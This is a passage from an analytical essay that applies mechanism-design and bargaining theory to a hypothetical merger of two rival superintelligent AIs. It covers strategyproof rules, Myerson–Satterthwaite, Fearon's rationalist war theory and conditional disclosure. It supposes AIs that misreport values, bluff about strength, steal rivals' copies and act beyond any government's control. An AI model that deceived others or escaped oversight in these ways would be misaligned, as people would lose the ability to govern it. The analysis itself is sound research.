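### Why a cleverer protocol doesn't help

Instead of submitting utility functions, two AIs could exchange offers, make sealed bids, or answer questions that depend on earlier answers. But if the protocol gives each AI a strategy that is best whatever the other does, they could get the same result by submitting utility functions.

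To see why, suppose a program takes each AI's reported utility function, works out the best strategy for that function, and plays it on the AI's behalf. An AI that lies only makes the program play a strategy meant for an AI with different values. It could have played that strategy in the original protocol and had no reason to. So honesty is the best policy, and the protocol and program together form a strategyproof rule of the kind Hylland studied. This argument, called the revelation principle, also works for the weaker standard. If each AI's strategy is only the best on average, given how it expects the other to play, the program gives an incentive compatible rule.

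Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, reaches the same conclusion directly for protocols. If there are finitely many players, outcomes and strategies, and every player has a best strategy for each utility function it might hold, the protocol is a lottery over protocols that one player controls and protocols limited to two fixed outcomes. A player who controls a protocol may still have a limited set of choices, so this result is less restrictive than Hylland's.

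The format can still affect how easily the parties can see that honesty is their best policy. Economists call a rule obviously strategyproof if, whenever a lie would first depart from honesty, the worst possible outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best possible outcome of the lie. *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation* (Mackenzie, 2018) proves that any rule that can meet this stricter standard can do so by having the parties take turns making public announcements about their private information. This format might appeal to AIs that don't trust a mediator, but it adds no new rules to choose from, because every obviously strategyproof rule is also strategyproof.

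The revelation principle assumes that an AI can act as if it had any values it likes. A protocol that made each AI hand over code it could not fake would rule out some lies, and these theorems would no longer apply in the same way.

### What random dictatorship costs

Under random dictatorship, A and B would draw lots and build a successor that pursues only the winner's utility function. The odds don't have to be even, but the AIs have to fix them before either reports its values.

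If a lottery with even odds gives the winner both resources, X and Y, each AI has an even chance of 100 or 0 and expects 50. An honest Nash deal would give A 58.3 and B 50, so the lottery gives A 8.3 less and B the same, though a different division would have given both 53.8. An AI that dislikes risk would value the lottery at less than 50. It would do better if both resources were split evenly, which also requires no reports and gives each side 50 for certain.

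But if the AIs can lie, they won't get the deals Nash's rule would produce from honest reports. When both lie under Nash's rule, they risk doing worse than under random dictatorship only if they fail to settle on the same false ratio. So in this example, random dictatorship mainly protects the AIs from the consequences of misjudging each other.

Random dictatorship wastes less the more A's and B's goals conflict. If both valued X and Y at 60/40, their utilities would add up to 100 under any division, so nothing would be wasted. If A valued them at 90/10 and B at 10/90, each could take the resource it cares about more and get 90. Random dictatorship would still give each only 50 on average, because the winner would also take the other resource for the sake of the last 10.

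So random dictatorship costs the most when the AIs have the most to gain from merging.

### Limiting what the winner can take

Hylland's theorem assumes that the rule must work for any utility functions the parties might have. That seems appropriate when both AIs care about the same thing, such as what happens to Earth. When they are dividing resources, their preferences may be simpler. In the X and Y example, each AI wants more of both resources, its total utility is the sum of the utility it gets from each, and it doesn't care what the other AI does with its share.

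Guo and Conitzer (2010), in *Strategy-proof Allocation of Multiple Items between Two Agents without Payments or Priors*, study this case and observe that once the other party's report is fixed, a party is in effect choosing from a menu of divisions. If a coin toss decides who chooses, and the menu doesn't depend on either party's report, the chooser has no reason to lie and the other party's report has no effect. Random dictatorship is the version where the menu includes taking everything. A more restrictive menu can make the chooser leave behind what it values least.

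Guo and Conitzer do this with artificial money. The winner spends a fixed budget on the two resources, and each becomes more expensive as the winner buys more of it. The loser gets whatever remains. When each side's values are scaled to add up to 100, their combined utility is always at least 82.8 percent of the highest possible total. An even split guarantees only 50 percent.

Cheung (2016), in *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior*, improves the guarantee to five sixths, or 83.3 percent. Cheung's formula is equivalent to a coin toss followed by a choice from a menu. The winner can take all of one resource, about 69 percent of both, or one of a range of mixtures in between. In the running example, A would take 86 percent of X and 42 percent of Y if it won, and B would take 77 percent of X and 60 percent of Y. On average, A gets 50.6 and B gets 50.8. The rule does far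 better when the AIs want different things:

| A's ratio | B's ratio | Random dictatorship | Cheung's rule | Honest Nash deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 60/40 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 70/30 | 60/40 | 50 and 50 | 50.6 and 50.8 | 58.3 and 50 |
| 70/30 | 40/60 | 50 and 50 | 54.0 and 55.2 | 70 and 60 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 50 and 50 | 90 and 90 | 90 and 90 |

The guarantee can't be improved much. Cheung's calculations show that no strategyproof rule that hands out all of both resources can guarantee more than five sixths, to within a billionth. A rule that withholds a little can do slightly better, but never above 86.4 percent. A real merger would cover far more than two resources, and Guo and Conitzer prove that the guarantee from their rising-price rules falls to half as the number of resources grows. Cheung raises it to 67.8 percent with a rule that sometimes leaves part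 of the resources unused.

None of these rules is fully efficient. If A wins the toss under Cheung's rule, it holds some Y and B holds some X, so both would gain from a further swap. The contract would have to forbid that swap, because an AI that expected to trade later might no longer want to report honestly. Schummer's *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency on restricted domains* shows that even when two parties have preferences as simple as A's and B's, the only rules that are both strategyproof and efficient are dictatorships.

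Other simple kinds of preferences lead to the same result. Schummer (1999), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency for Small Domains of Preferences over Public Goods*, finds it when two parties decide how much of a private good to turn into something they share. Ju (2000), in *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency in exchange economies*, finds it when two parties trade goods over time or share risks. A long-lived successor would presumably do both for its makers.

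Menus can also produce a compromise when the AIs are choosing among whole outcomes. *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers* (Barberà, Bogomolnaia and van der Stel, 1998) describes a large class of strategyproof rules, including some in which a party picks from a fixed set of lotteries. Suppose A's favorite is P and B's is Q, each considers the other's favorite worthless, and both value R at 90 percent of their favorite. The winner of a coin toss may choose either R for certain or a lottery that gives one of P and Q an 80 percent chance and the other 20 percent. Either AI would choose R, so both get 90, compared with an average of 50 if R weren't available. Hylland's theorem doesn't exclude this rule, because the rule violates the theorem's condition about shared favorites. If both AIs liked P best, they would have only an 80 percent chance of getting it. The designer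 also has to know beforehand that R is a likely compromise.

Another way to restrict preferences is to assume that parties don't notice tiny differences in utility. In a three-outcome example, Dutta and colleagues find a strategyproof rule that gives a compromise a small chance of winning. If the smallest noticeable difference is a tenth of the utility difference between the best and worst outcomes, that chance is at most 9 percent, and it approaches zero as the smallest noticeable difference does.

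### Trading from what each side already holds

Rival AIs might start with their own resources and look for a trade. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that no rule for trading between two parties can be strategyproof, be efficient, and leave neither party worse off than it started.

The running example shows why. Suppose each AI already controls half of X and half of Y, worth 50 to it, and the rule always finds an efficient trade that leaves each side with at least 50 by its reported values. B can claim a ratio just short of A's 70/30. The reported values then leave almost nothing to gain from trading, so the rule can only choose deals that give B all of Y and about 29 percent of X, which is worth about 57.1 by B's true values. A can likewise claim a ratio just above B's 60/40, which forces the rule to give A about 83 percent of X, worth about 58.3. To keep both AIs honest, the rule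 would have to give each at least that much when both tell the truth, but giving A 58.3 leaves B with only 50.

Honest trade becomes possible if the designer gives up efficiency. *Strategy-Proof Exchange* (Jackson and Barbera, 1995) finds that strategyproof trading rules amount to exchanging goods in a limited number of proportions fixed in advance. For example, a contract could let A and B exchange two units of Y for one unit of X, in whatever quantity both are willing to trade. Starting from an even split, they would make the same trade as before, leaving A with 52.5 and B with 55. Neither can gain by lying because neither can change the rate.

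This is better for both AIs than Cheung's rule, but only if the rate is well chosen. A will give up to 2.33 units of Y for a unit of X, and B will accept anything above 1.5. At a rate of one for one, B would refuse to trade away any X, and both AIs would stay at 50. The designer has to find a rate between 1.5 and 2.33 without using the reports, since a rate that responded to them would again give the AIs a reason to lie.

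### Worst cases and typical gains

A rule fails to be strategyproof if even one lie, in one unlikely situation, brings a tiny gain. A designer might therefore reasonably object that these theorems are weak evidence of how much lying would happen in practice. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) partly addresses this objection by requiring that honesty be the best policy only for parties whose utility functions belong to a set chosen in advance.

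The running example gives the objection some support. Suppose Nash's rule divides X and Y, A is honest, and B knows so little about A that every ratio from 0/100 to 100/0 seems equally likely. B expects 55.5 from an honest report. Its best lie, claiming about 72/28, raises this to 57.3, a gain of 3 percent, compared with a 13 percent gain from lying when B knows that A's ratio is 70/30. Armstrong showed that if B can report any utility function, it can take nearly everything.

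The typical gain therefore depends on what the liar knows and what the contract lets it claim. A false ballot in a large election will probably change nothing, but in a merger of two AIs each report is half of the rule's input, and either AI may have spent years studying the other or have stolen a copy of it. Even a gain of 3 percent could be worth lying for if the successor will control most of the world's resources.

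## Account for each side's power to walk away

The few strategyproof rules give up much of what a merger could gain, so a designer might settle for the weaker standard of incentive compatibility. In 1979 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that such rules can always reach efficient outcomes if the parties can pay each other. But Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, point out that under those rules a party that knows its own values may expect to do worse than with no deal.

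Rival AIs can refuse to merge, whereas a government could force its citizens to accept such a rule. A merger therefore also needs voluntary participation, meaning that each party expects to do at least as well in the deal as at its disagreement point. This requirement substantially limits which rules can work.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a seller who owns a single object and a buyer who can pay for it. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range. The ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile. Both parties are risk-neutral, and an extra unit of money is worth the same to them however much they have.

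The theorem is that no trading rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Each side does best on average by reporting its value honestly if the other side does.
- Neither side, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no subsidy from outside.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and never when the seller does.

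Because of the revelation principle, the same limit applies to any form of haggling, however many rounds of offers it has.

To see why, return to Z, the resource B controls and A would like to get in exchange for computing time. Suppose Z's value to each AI, measured in computing time, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

If Z is worth 0.6 to A, A could claim 0.59. It would then get Z as often, and on the same terms, as an AI whose true value was 0.59, but it would be 0.01 better off each time it got Z. A must do at least as well by being honest as by telling this lie. So an AI with a value of 0.6 must expect to gain more than one with a value of 0.59, by at least 0.01 times the chance that the AI with the lower value gets Z. Under an efficient rule that chance is 59 percent, since B's value is below 0.59 that often. If we add up these steps from 0 to v, we find that A must expect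 a gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible values of v. By the same reasoning, B must expect an average gain of at least 1/6, or it would exaggerate how much it values Z.

Keeping both sides honest therefore requires giving them a combined gain of 1/3 on average. But the trades create an average gain of only 1/6, because A values Z more than B does half the time, and the difference in those cases averages 1/3. Somebody else would have to supply the missing 1/6.

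Without a subsidy, the rule has to block some worthwhile trades. Blocking them makes each side less likely to trade, which reduces what that side must earn for being honest. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best rule transfers Z only if it is worth at least 1/4 more to A than to B. The average gain is then 9/64, about 84 percent of the possible 1/6. The rule blocks the 44 percent of worthwhile trades that have the least to gain.

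A simple bargaining game does equally well. Both AIs name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if A's offer is at least as high as B's asking price. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which B asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4, and A offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12. Suppose Z is worth 0.3 to B and 0.5 to A. B then asks for 0.45 and A offers about 0.42. Because both shaded their prices, they miss a trade worth 0.2, and neither knows that a deal was available.

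A cruder option is to fix the price at 1/2 in advance and let each side accept or refuse. Like the fixed exchange rate between X and Y, a fixed price gives neither side a reason to lie. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that some fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. In this example, a price of 1/2 loses only a quarter.

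The parties could also go through a broker, but a broker may have its own interests. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that a broker trying to maximize its profit would allow a trade only if Z is worth at least 1/2 more to A. This restriction halves the total gain, and the broker keeps half of what remains.

| Rule for trading Z | When Z changes hands | Average total gain | Share of possible gain |
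|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with an outside subsidy of 1/6 | A's value is higher | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best voluntary rule without a subsidy | A's value is higher by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | B's value is below 1/2 and A's is above | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker maximizing its own profit | A's value is higher by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

### How far the theorem applies to a merger

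In a merger, the object being traded is control over something one AI already holds, such as Z, or its power to block one of the other AI's plans. Anything that both sides value equally and can hand over in any amount, such as computing time, serves as money. The price is how much of it the successor must devote to the goals of the AI that gives up the object. If both AIs misreport how much they value the object to get a better price, the successor may leave Z serving the goals of the AI that cares less about it, or the AIs may not merge at all.

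AIs that merge their utility functions might prefer to compensate each other with weight in the merged function, but weight works poorly for this. When A and B divide X and Y, for example, any weight for A between about 0.46 and 0.57 gives X to A and Y to B. Extra weight within that range is worth nothing to A, but just above it A gets both X and Y. The value of a little more weight also depends on the utility functions, which the two sides are hiding.

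The assumption about money matters to the result. Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop it in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* and find that efficient trade is possible if the parties' utility functions are not too responsive to their private information. In a later version, they find that enough risk aversion can also make efficient trade possible, as can a large enough effect of wealth on what the object is worth to a party. So two AIs that dislike gambling might do better than the theorem suggests. An AI that wants as much computing power as it can get, and values each unit as much as the last, would be closer to the traders in the theorem.

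A real merger would also cover a great many resources, and economists are still working out much smaller cases. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two agents negotiating over two assets. They call this a minimal departure from the classic setting, but describing each agent already takes three private numbers. The theorem also assumes that the two sides' values are independent, and two AIs trained on similar data might have similar values. The figure of 84 percent therefore illustrates the losses private information can cause and isn't a forecast for a merger.

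The theorem also assumes that each value can fall anywhere in its range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 is then fully efficient, because both sides accept it exactly when a trade is worthwhile. But if the values in between have even a small chance of occurring, full efficiency is impossible again.

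The problem disappears if the ranges of possible values don't overlap. Suppose both AIs know that Z is worth at most 0.4 to B and at least 0.6 to A. A price of 0.5 is always acceptable to both, so neither needs to report its value.

An efficient rule is possible even with overlapping ranges if walking away would hurt both sides enough. In the uniform example, suppose both AIs know that a breakdown would leave each of them worse off than it is now, perhaps because they would have to spend resources guarding against each other. Each will then accept a rule under which it expects a small loss, as long as a breakdown would be worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula gives a shortfall of 1/6, so no subsidy is needed if a breakdown would leave each side at least 1/12 worse off than it is now. Two AIs facing a ruinous war should therefore find it easier to merge honestly than two that could live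 comfortably side by side.

That is encouraging, but it assumes that both AIs know how much each would lose if negotiations broke down. If a breakdown means war, those losses depend on who would win, and each side may be hiding its strength.

### Why rational rivals fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever go to war when both sides lose something by fighting. In his example, two parties can divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any division that gives each of them at least $31. If one side had a 70 percent chance of winning, war would be worth $50 to it and $10 to the other, which would still leave $40 to bargain over. As long as the stakes are divisible and neither side enjoys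 gambling, some peaceful deal is better for both.

There may be no deal that both sides would accept if they disagree about who would win a war. If each is sure of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 satisfies both. At least one of them must be wrong, and they could find out by sharing what they know. But Fearon's first explanation for war is that each side has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it.

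The motive to exaggerate is the same one that led B to inflate its disagreement payoff under Nash's rule. Fearon shows why this motive makes mere statements uninformative. Suppose A would demand less if B said it was ready to fight. B would then say so whether or not it was true, so A learns nothing from the statement and has no reason to change its demand. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

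A side can also have a reason to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces, and it knew how far its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and revealing Japan's plan would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI that has found a flaw in its rival's defenses has a similar problem, because the rival could fix the flaw once it knew about it. A designer therefore can't assume that an AI is weak because it claims to be.

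A signal of strength is convincing only if a weaker party would be afraid to send it. Mobilizing an army is such a signal, but it also makes war more likely.

Fearon's second explanation is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose A would win a war 30 percent of the time today but 80 percent of the time next year. A could promise to be generous next year, but once it is stronger it will have reason to demand more. B may prefer to fight now, with a 70 percent chance of winning, even if A gives up everything it can in the meantime. Both sides know this, so better information would not help. A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than duel, but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back.

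Fearon also considers stakes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing because the parties can usually add side payments or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems too.

A merger could solve the commitment problem, because a successor that pursues the agreed goal would not go back on the deal when one side's position improved. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which concerns AIs with broad abilities at or above human level, calls this arrangement a "value handshake" and treats it as a reason for optimism. But the successor would also keep to a deal that one side had won by bluffing.

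### When an honest peace is impossible

Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, calculate how destructive war has to be before two parties can be sure of avoiding it when each knows its own strength but not the other's. In their model, the parties either share a prize peacefully or fight over it. War destroys part of the prize, and the winner takes the rest.

Suppose A and B are each equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, and two sides of equal strength each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength therefore has a 65 percent chance of winning.

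If war would destroy 20 percent of the prize and both AIs could see each other's strength, they could easily agree on a peaceful split. In a war between a strong AI and a weak one, the strong AI could expect 64 percent of the prize and the weak one 16 percent. If they avoided war and divided the 20 percent they saved equally, they would get 74 and 26 percent. Two equally strong AIs would get 50 percent each.

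Now suppose the AIs have to report their strength. Against an honest opponent, a weak side that tells the truth expects 38 percent of the prize, the average of 50 and 26. If it claims to be strong, it expects 62 percent, the average of 74 and 50. Both sides will therefore always claim to be strong, and each will get half. But a side that is strong would rather fight than accept half, because it expects to win 65 percent of the 80 percent that survives a war, which is 52 percent of the original prize.

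No other way of dividing the prize can solve this. If a rule never leads to war, a side's share depends only on its report, not its true strength. A weak side could get whatever a strong side gets by making the same report, so a rule that keeps a side honest must give it the same average share whether it is weak or strong. The shares of A and B add up to the whole prize, so at least one of them averages no more than half. If that side is strong, it will accept only if half the prize is worth at least 65 percent of what would survive a war. Peace is therefore guaranteed only if no more than about 77 percent of the prize would survive, meaning war destroys at least about 23 percent.

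If war is less destructive than that, even the best rule has to let some wars happen. Bester and Wärneryd derive the rule that keeps them as rare as possible, and their formulas give these results:

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Two strong sides fight | A strong and a weak side fight | Overall chance of war | Average share of the prize lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.1% or more | Never | Never | 0% | 0% |
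| 20% | 57% of the time | Never | 14% | 2.9% |
| 10% | Always | 71% of the time | 60% | 6.0% |
| Almost nothing | Always | Almost always | Almost 75% | Almost 0% |

Under the rule, two weak sides never fight. When war destroys 20 percent of the prize, a strong side gets 60 percent of the prize against a weak one, and a weak side might bluff to get that share. But if its opponent is strong, the bluffer has a 57 percent chance of a war it will probably lose. That risk is just large enough to remove the gain from bluffing.

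The contract may be hard to carry out. Once both sides have honestly reported that they are strong, they know they are evenly matched, and both would prefer an even split to a war. But if they could renegotiate then, weak sides would start bluffing again. Bester and Wärneryd acknowledge that their approach assumes a third party able to enforce the contract, and that such a party may be hard to find. Removing the enforcer doesn't help, because the model already allows any outcome the two sides could reach by bargaining alone.

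The 23 percent threshold depends on how likely each side is to be weak. If that chance is 90 percent, war has to destroy 35 percent of the prize before peace is guaranteed. If it is 10 percent, about 6 percent is enough. The threshold rises with the chance of weakness because a strong side is more eager to fight when it expects a weak opponent. If war would destroy more than half the prize, an even split is acceptable whatever the odds.

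In this model, peace is always better for the two sides together, and both know it. So when strength is hidden, a deal has to be better than no deal by a wide margin, and it isn't enough for both AIs to know that it is better.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, find that uncertainty about a rival's costs of war can be fairly harmless, while uncertainty about its strength makes peace much harder to guarantee. For example, if both sides know that they are evenly matched, each will accept an even split whatever a war would cost it. According to *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict*, war may be unavoidable when each side is unsure what policy the other wants, but in that setting ordinary talk can bring about peace and efficient agreements. A designer should therefore worry more about bluffs over strength than about bluffs over the costs of war, and shouldn't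 assume that everything the AIs tell each other is worthless.

### Can superintelligences price in the war?

On an optimistic view, sufficiently intelligent AIs would avoid these problems. They would know that war wastes resources, agree on how it would probably end, and weight their values in the merged utility function to match that outcome. If one AI could destroy half of what the other values, the merged function would give more weight to the first AI's values. Neither would need to build weapons or fight, because the deal would already reflect what each could do.

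This works when both sides can observe the relevant facts or when war would be devastating enough. But intelligence alone doesn't reveal what a rival is hiding. The AIs in the example above make no mistakes, and they know the odds of every fight, how much war would destroy, and how likely the other side is to be strong. They still can't guarantee peace, because the right terms depend on a fact that only one of them knows and has a reason to misstate.

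Rival AIs might also regard war as less destructive than people would. If both care mainly about what they can do with distant galaxies over billions of years, a war that ruined Earth might destroy only a tiny fraction of what they are competing for. That might put them in the lower rows of the table, where war is the most likely outcome. But they would still regard a war as very destructive if it might leave neither of them able to reach those galaxies.

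In the last row of the table, where fighting destroys almost nothing, wars are common but waste very little. The AIs could therefore agree to settle the dispute with a small contest, such as a war in a sealed-off region or a simulation, and build the successor that the winner wants. But the contest would have to depend on the same hidden strengths as a real war. An AI whose advantage is a secret weapon would have to use it, and the loser would see how it works. If the loser could then back out, it might do better in a real war than it did in the contest.

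The AIs could prove their strength instead of fighting. If a strong side can do so without putting itself at a disadvantage, it will, and its opponent can conclude that a side that offers no proof is weak. But *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case in which proving strength also exposes a weakness. One country doesn't know whether its neighbor's army is strong, or which of two places is the neighbor's weak point. Inspectors sent to assess the army would also discover the weak point, which their own country could then attack. A strong neighbor may therefore refuse the inspection, and if the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the two go to war.

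DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side uses a device, such as a computer program, that reveals that side's secrets only if the other side's device is committed to doing the same and to carrying out the agreed deal. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. They prove that such devices can support any feasible deal that leaves each side at least as well off as it would be under the other's punishment, including efficient deals of the sort that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't apply here because neither side has to trust what the other claims.

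The proof assumes that no side can disclose something false. That may be realistic for some kinds of strength, since only an AI that has a weapon can demonstrate one. An AI can't demonstrate a preference in the same way, because any capable AI could act as if it had that preference.

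## Decide what to give up in exchange for honest reports

If nobody can prove what the AIs want, a merger needs another way to get honest reports. Economists have worked out several, but each requires the parties to give up something they would rather keep, and most depend on somebody knowing certain facts about the parties in advance. For two AIs built in secret by rival projects, those facts may be harder to obtain than whatever the parties have to give up.

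### Give up the right to refuse

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet devised payments that charge each party for the average harm its report does to the other. The payments work only if neither party can leave after learning its own values.

Take Z again, the resource that B controls and A would like to have. Its value to each AI, measured in computing time, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Call A's report v and B's report c. Z goes to the AI with the higher report, and A pays B

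1/4 + (v² − c²)/2

whether or not Z changes hands.

Suppose Z is worth 0.5 to A. Claiming 0.6 would make A 10 percentage points more likely to get Z, which is worth 0.05 to it, but would raise its payment by 0.055. Claiming 0.4 would lower its payment by 0.045 but reduce its expected value from Z by 0.05. The extra 0.055 A pays for claiming 0.6 equals B's average loss, because the lie changes who gets Z only when B's value is between 0.5 and 0.6. B faces the same kind of charge for its own report. The fixed 1/4 is there only to treat the two sides alike, and it doesn't affect honesty because no report can change it.

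Z now always goes to the AI that values it more, so the average total gain is the full 1/6, compared with 9/64 under the best voluntary rule. But an AI that has little to gain from a trade can end up worse off. If Z is worth 0.1 to A and 0.2 to B, Z stays with B, and A pays 0.235 and gets nothing in return. Once each AI knows its own value, A expects to lose if its value is below about 0.41, and B expects to lose if its value is above about 0.59.

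Narahari (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanisms*, presents this scheme as a way to get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by settling for a weaker kind of honesty. Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, notes that the stronger Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which generalize the second-price auction, make honesty best whatever the others report, but may not balance. If Z is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, A pays 0.3 and B receives 0.5, so an outsider must supply the remaining 0.2, and two AIs negotiating alone have no such outsider.

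Accepting the weaker kind of honesty is a real concession. Under d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's formula, A pays 0.33 in the same case. If B has stolen A's report, B can claim that Z is worthless to it and collect 0.375.

The AIs also need something they can transfer to each other in exchange for honest reports. Weight in the merged utility function works poorly for this, and a chance of getting both resources would work better. Suppose the contract for X and Y sets aside a 20 percent chance that the successor will serve only one AI, initially 10 percent for each. Each AI values getting both resources at 100 and getting neither at 0. Moving one percentage point of that chance from B to A therefore lowers B's expected value by exactly 1 and raises A's by exactly 1, whatever their ratios and attitudes to risk. But the 20 percent chance that one AI takes both resources sacrifices the gains from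 dividing them sensibly, and neither AI can ever transfer more than 10 points.

It is less clear what would stop an AI from leaving. A government with power over both AIs could hold them to the contract, but the mergers that matter most may be between AIs that no government can still control. The other possibility is that both AIs would stay because they fear a breakdown more than the worst loss they could expect from the payments.

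### Agree before anyone has a secret

Neither AI would have to be forced to take part if it signed before it knew how much Z was worth to it. Each would then expect to gain 1/12 on average from the payments, compared with 9/128 from the best voluntary rule, so it would willingly give up the right to refuse. It would still have to be bound afterward, when it might learn that it would lose from the agreement.

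Signing early helps even more when the secret is a side's strength. In Bester and Wärneryd's model, if war destroys 20 percent of the prize, a strong side refuses an even split because it expects 52 percent from fighting. Before the sides know whether they will be strong, each expects only 40 percent from fighting, so both would accept an even split. They would accept it however little the war destroyed.

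Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a separate case for early deals. In its main example, the United States and China are racing for a decisive advantage that would give the winner 10,000 units of resources and leave the loser with 1. Each side values every tenfold increase in resources equally. At even odds, each values the race as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while a deal could give each 5,000. The surplus, meaning the resources left after each side gets just enough to accept a deal, is 98 percent of the total. It falls to 37 percent when one side is 95 percent sure of winning, and to 9 percent at 99 percent.

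Waiting shrinks the surplus on average because nobody can predict which way the odds will move. The side that is behind has the most to gain from signing now, and it can offer the leader a larger share in return for agreeing early.

In this example both sides know the same odds, so neither has anything to misreport. Hidden information is another reason to hurry, and may be the more important one for AIs. The surplus in the example comes entirely from risk aversion. If both sides valued each additional unit equally, the race would be worth about 5,000 units to each, and a deal would create no surplus. Such AIs would still gain from a deal if it avoided a destructive war or if they wanted different resources, and the timing of that deal matters because of what each side learns later.

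Timing is also the main difficulty. An AI might know what it ultimately wants from the start, so signing before it has private information could be impossible unless its developers sign on its behalf. An AI could more plausibly sign before learning how strong it will become or which resources will be useful for its goals. Even then, the other side would have reason to wonder whether an AI eager to sign had just received bad news about its prospects.

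Forethought worries most that parties will bind themselves before they are wise enough. It suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit, and letting a future AI model that both sides agree on void deals that were badly judged given what the parties could have known when they signed. Deals could also expire, though both sides might then race for a stronger position in the next round. These safeguards make sense for treaties between countries, but in a merger they partly restore the right to refuse that signing early was meant to remove. An AI that learns it got a poor deal has an incentive to call the deal a mistake, and only that AI may know whether it was. An expiry date also makes little sense if the parties will no longer exist when it arrives.

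Enforcement is also a problem, because an agreement signed early has to rely on untested monitoring and hold while one side may be pulling far ahead.

### Ration the claims

Another approach is possible because a merger would settle a huge number of questions at once. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) proposes letting each party report freely on which decisions matter most to it, but limiting how often it can make each claim.

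In a simplified version of their first example, A and B disagree about 100 questions. Getting its way on a question is worth either 1 or 2 to an AI, with equal probability, and the values are independent. If the AIs faced only one such question, both would claim it was worth 2, so a coin toss would have to decide, and each would get 0.75 on average. If their claims were believable, the question could go to whichever AI cared more, with a coin toss for ties, and each would get 0.875 on average.

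Now the contract requires each AI to claim a value of 2 on exactly 50 of the 100 questions and a value of 1 on the rest. A high claim wins three times out of four and a low claim wins one time in four, because the other AI's claim is equally likely to be high or low. A high claim therefore raises A's chance of winning a question by 50 percentage points, which is worth 1 to A if the question is important and 0.5 if it isn't. So A does best to use its high claims on the questions that are important to it.

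If 54 questions are important to A, the ration forces it to understate four of them. On average, each AI will misstate about 4 questions out of 100, but only about 40 out of 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein find that the shortfall from full efficiency generally shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of decisions. For two parties trading many items, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version whose losses shrink exponentially. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects one bound in the original paper to a looser one, but the main theorem still holds.

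The method works for any rule that is efficient on average before the parties learn their values. If A could gain by swapping its claims on two questions without changing what B gets on average, the rule could be improved, so it wouldn't be efficient.

It also gets around the theorem about voluntary trade. In a second example, a seller's value for an item is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a buyer's is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If they trade only one item, no voluntary rule can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. But if they trade many items, and each party must claim each of its five values for exactly a fifth of them, nearly all the worthwhile trades go through at a price midway between the claims. An unlucky seller could still lose, for instance if it valued all of 500 items at 0.7 or more. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let either party cancel the whole package after seeing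 the result. As the number of items grows, the chance that either will want to cancel approaches zero.

Under rationing, unlike under most incentive compatible rules, an AI that reports as honestly as its ration allows can be sure of getting close to its target payoff, whatever strategy the other AI uses. That would matter if each AI expected the other to cheat. The guarantee assumes that neither knows the other's values for particular items. If B had stolen A's list of values, it could put its highest asking prices on the items A wanted most.

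Even in a deal over billions of stars and galaxies, the number of objects matters less than the number of independent differences between them. If A values every galaxy for the same reason, asking about a billion of them amounts to asking the same question a billion times. The ration helps only if A cares about some galaxies much more than others, for reasons that don't all depend on one hidden fact.

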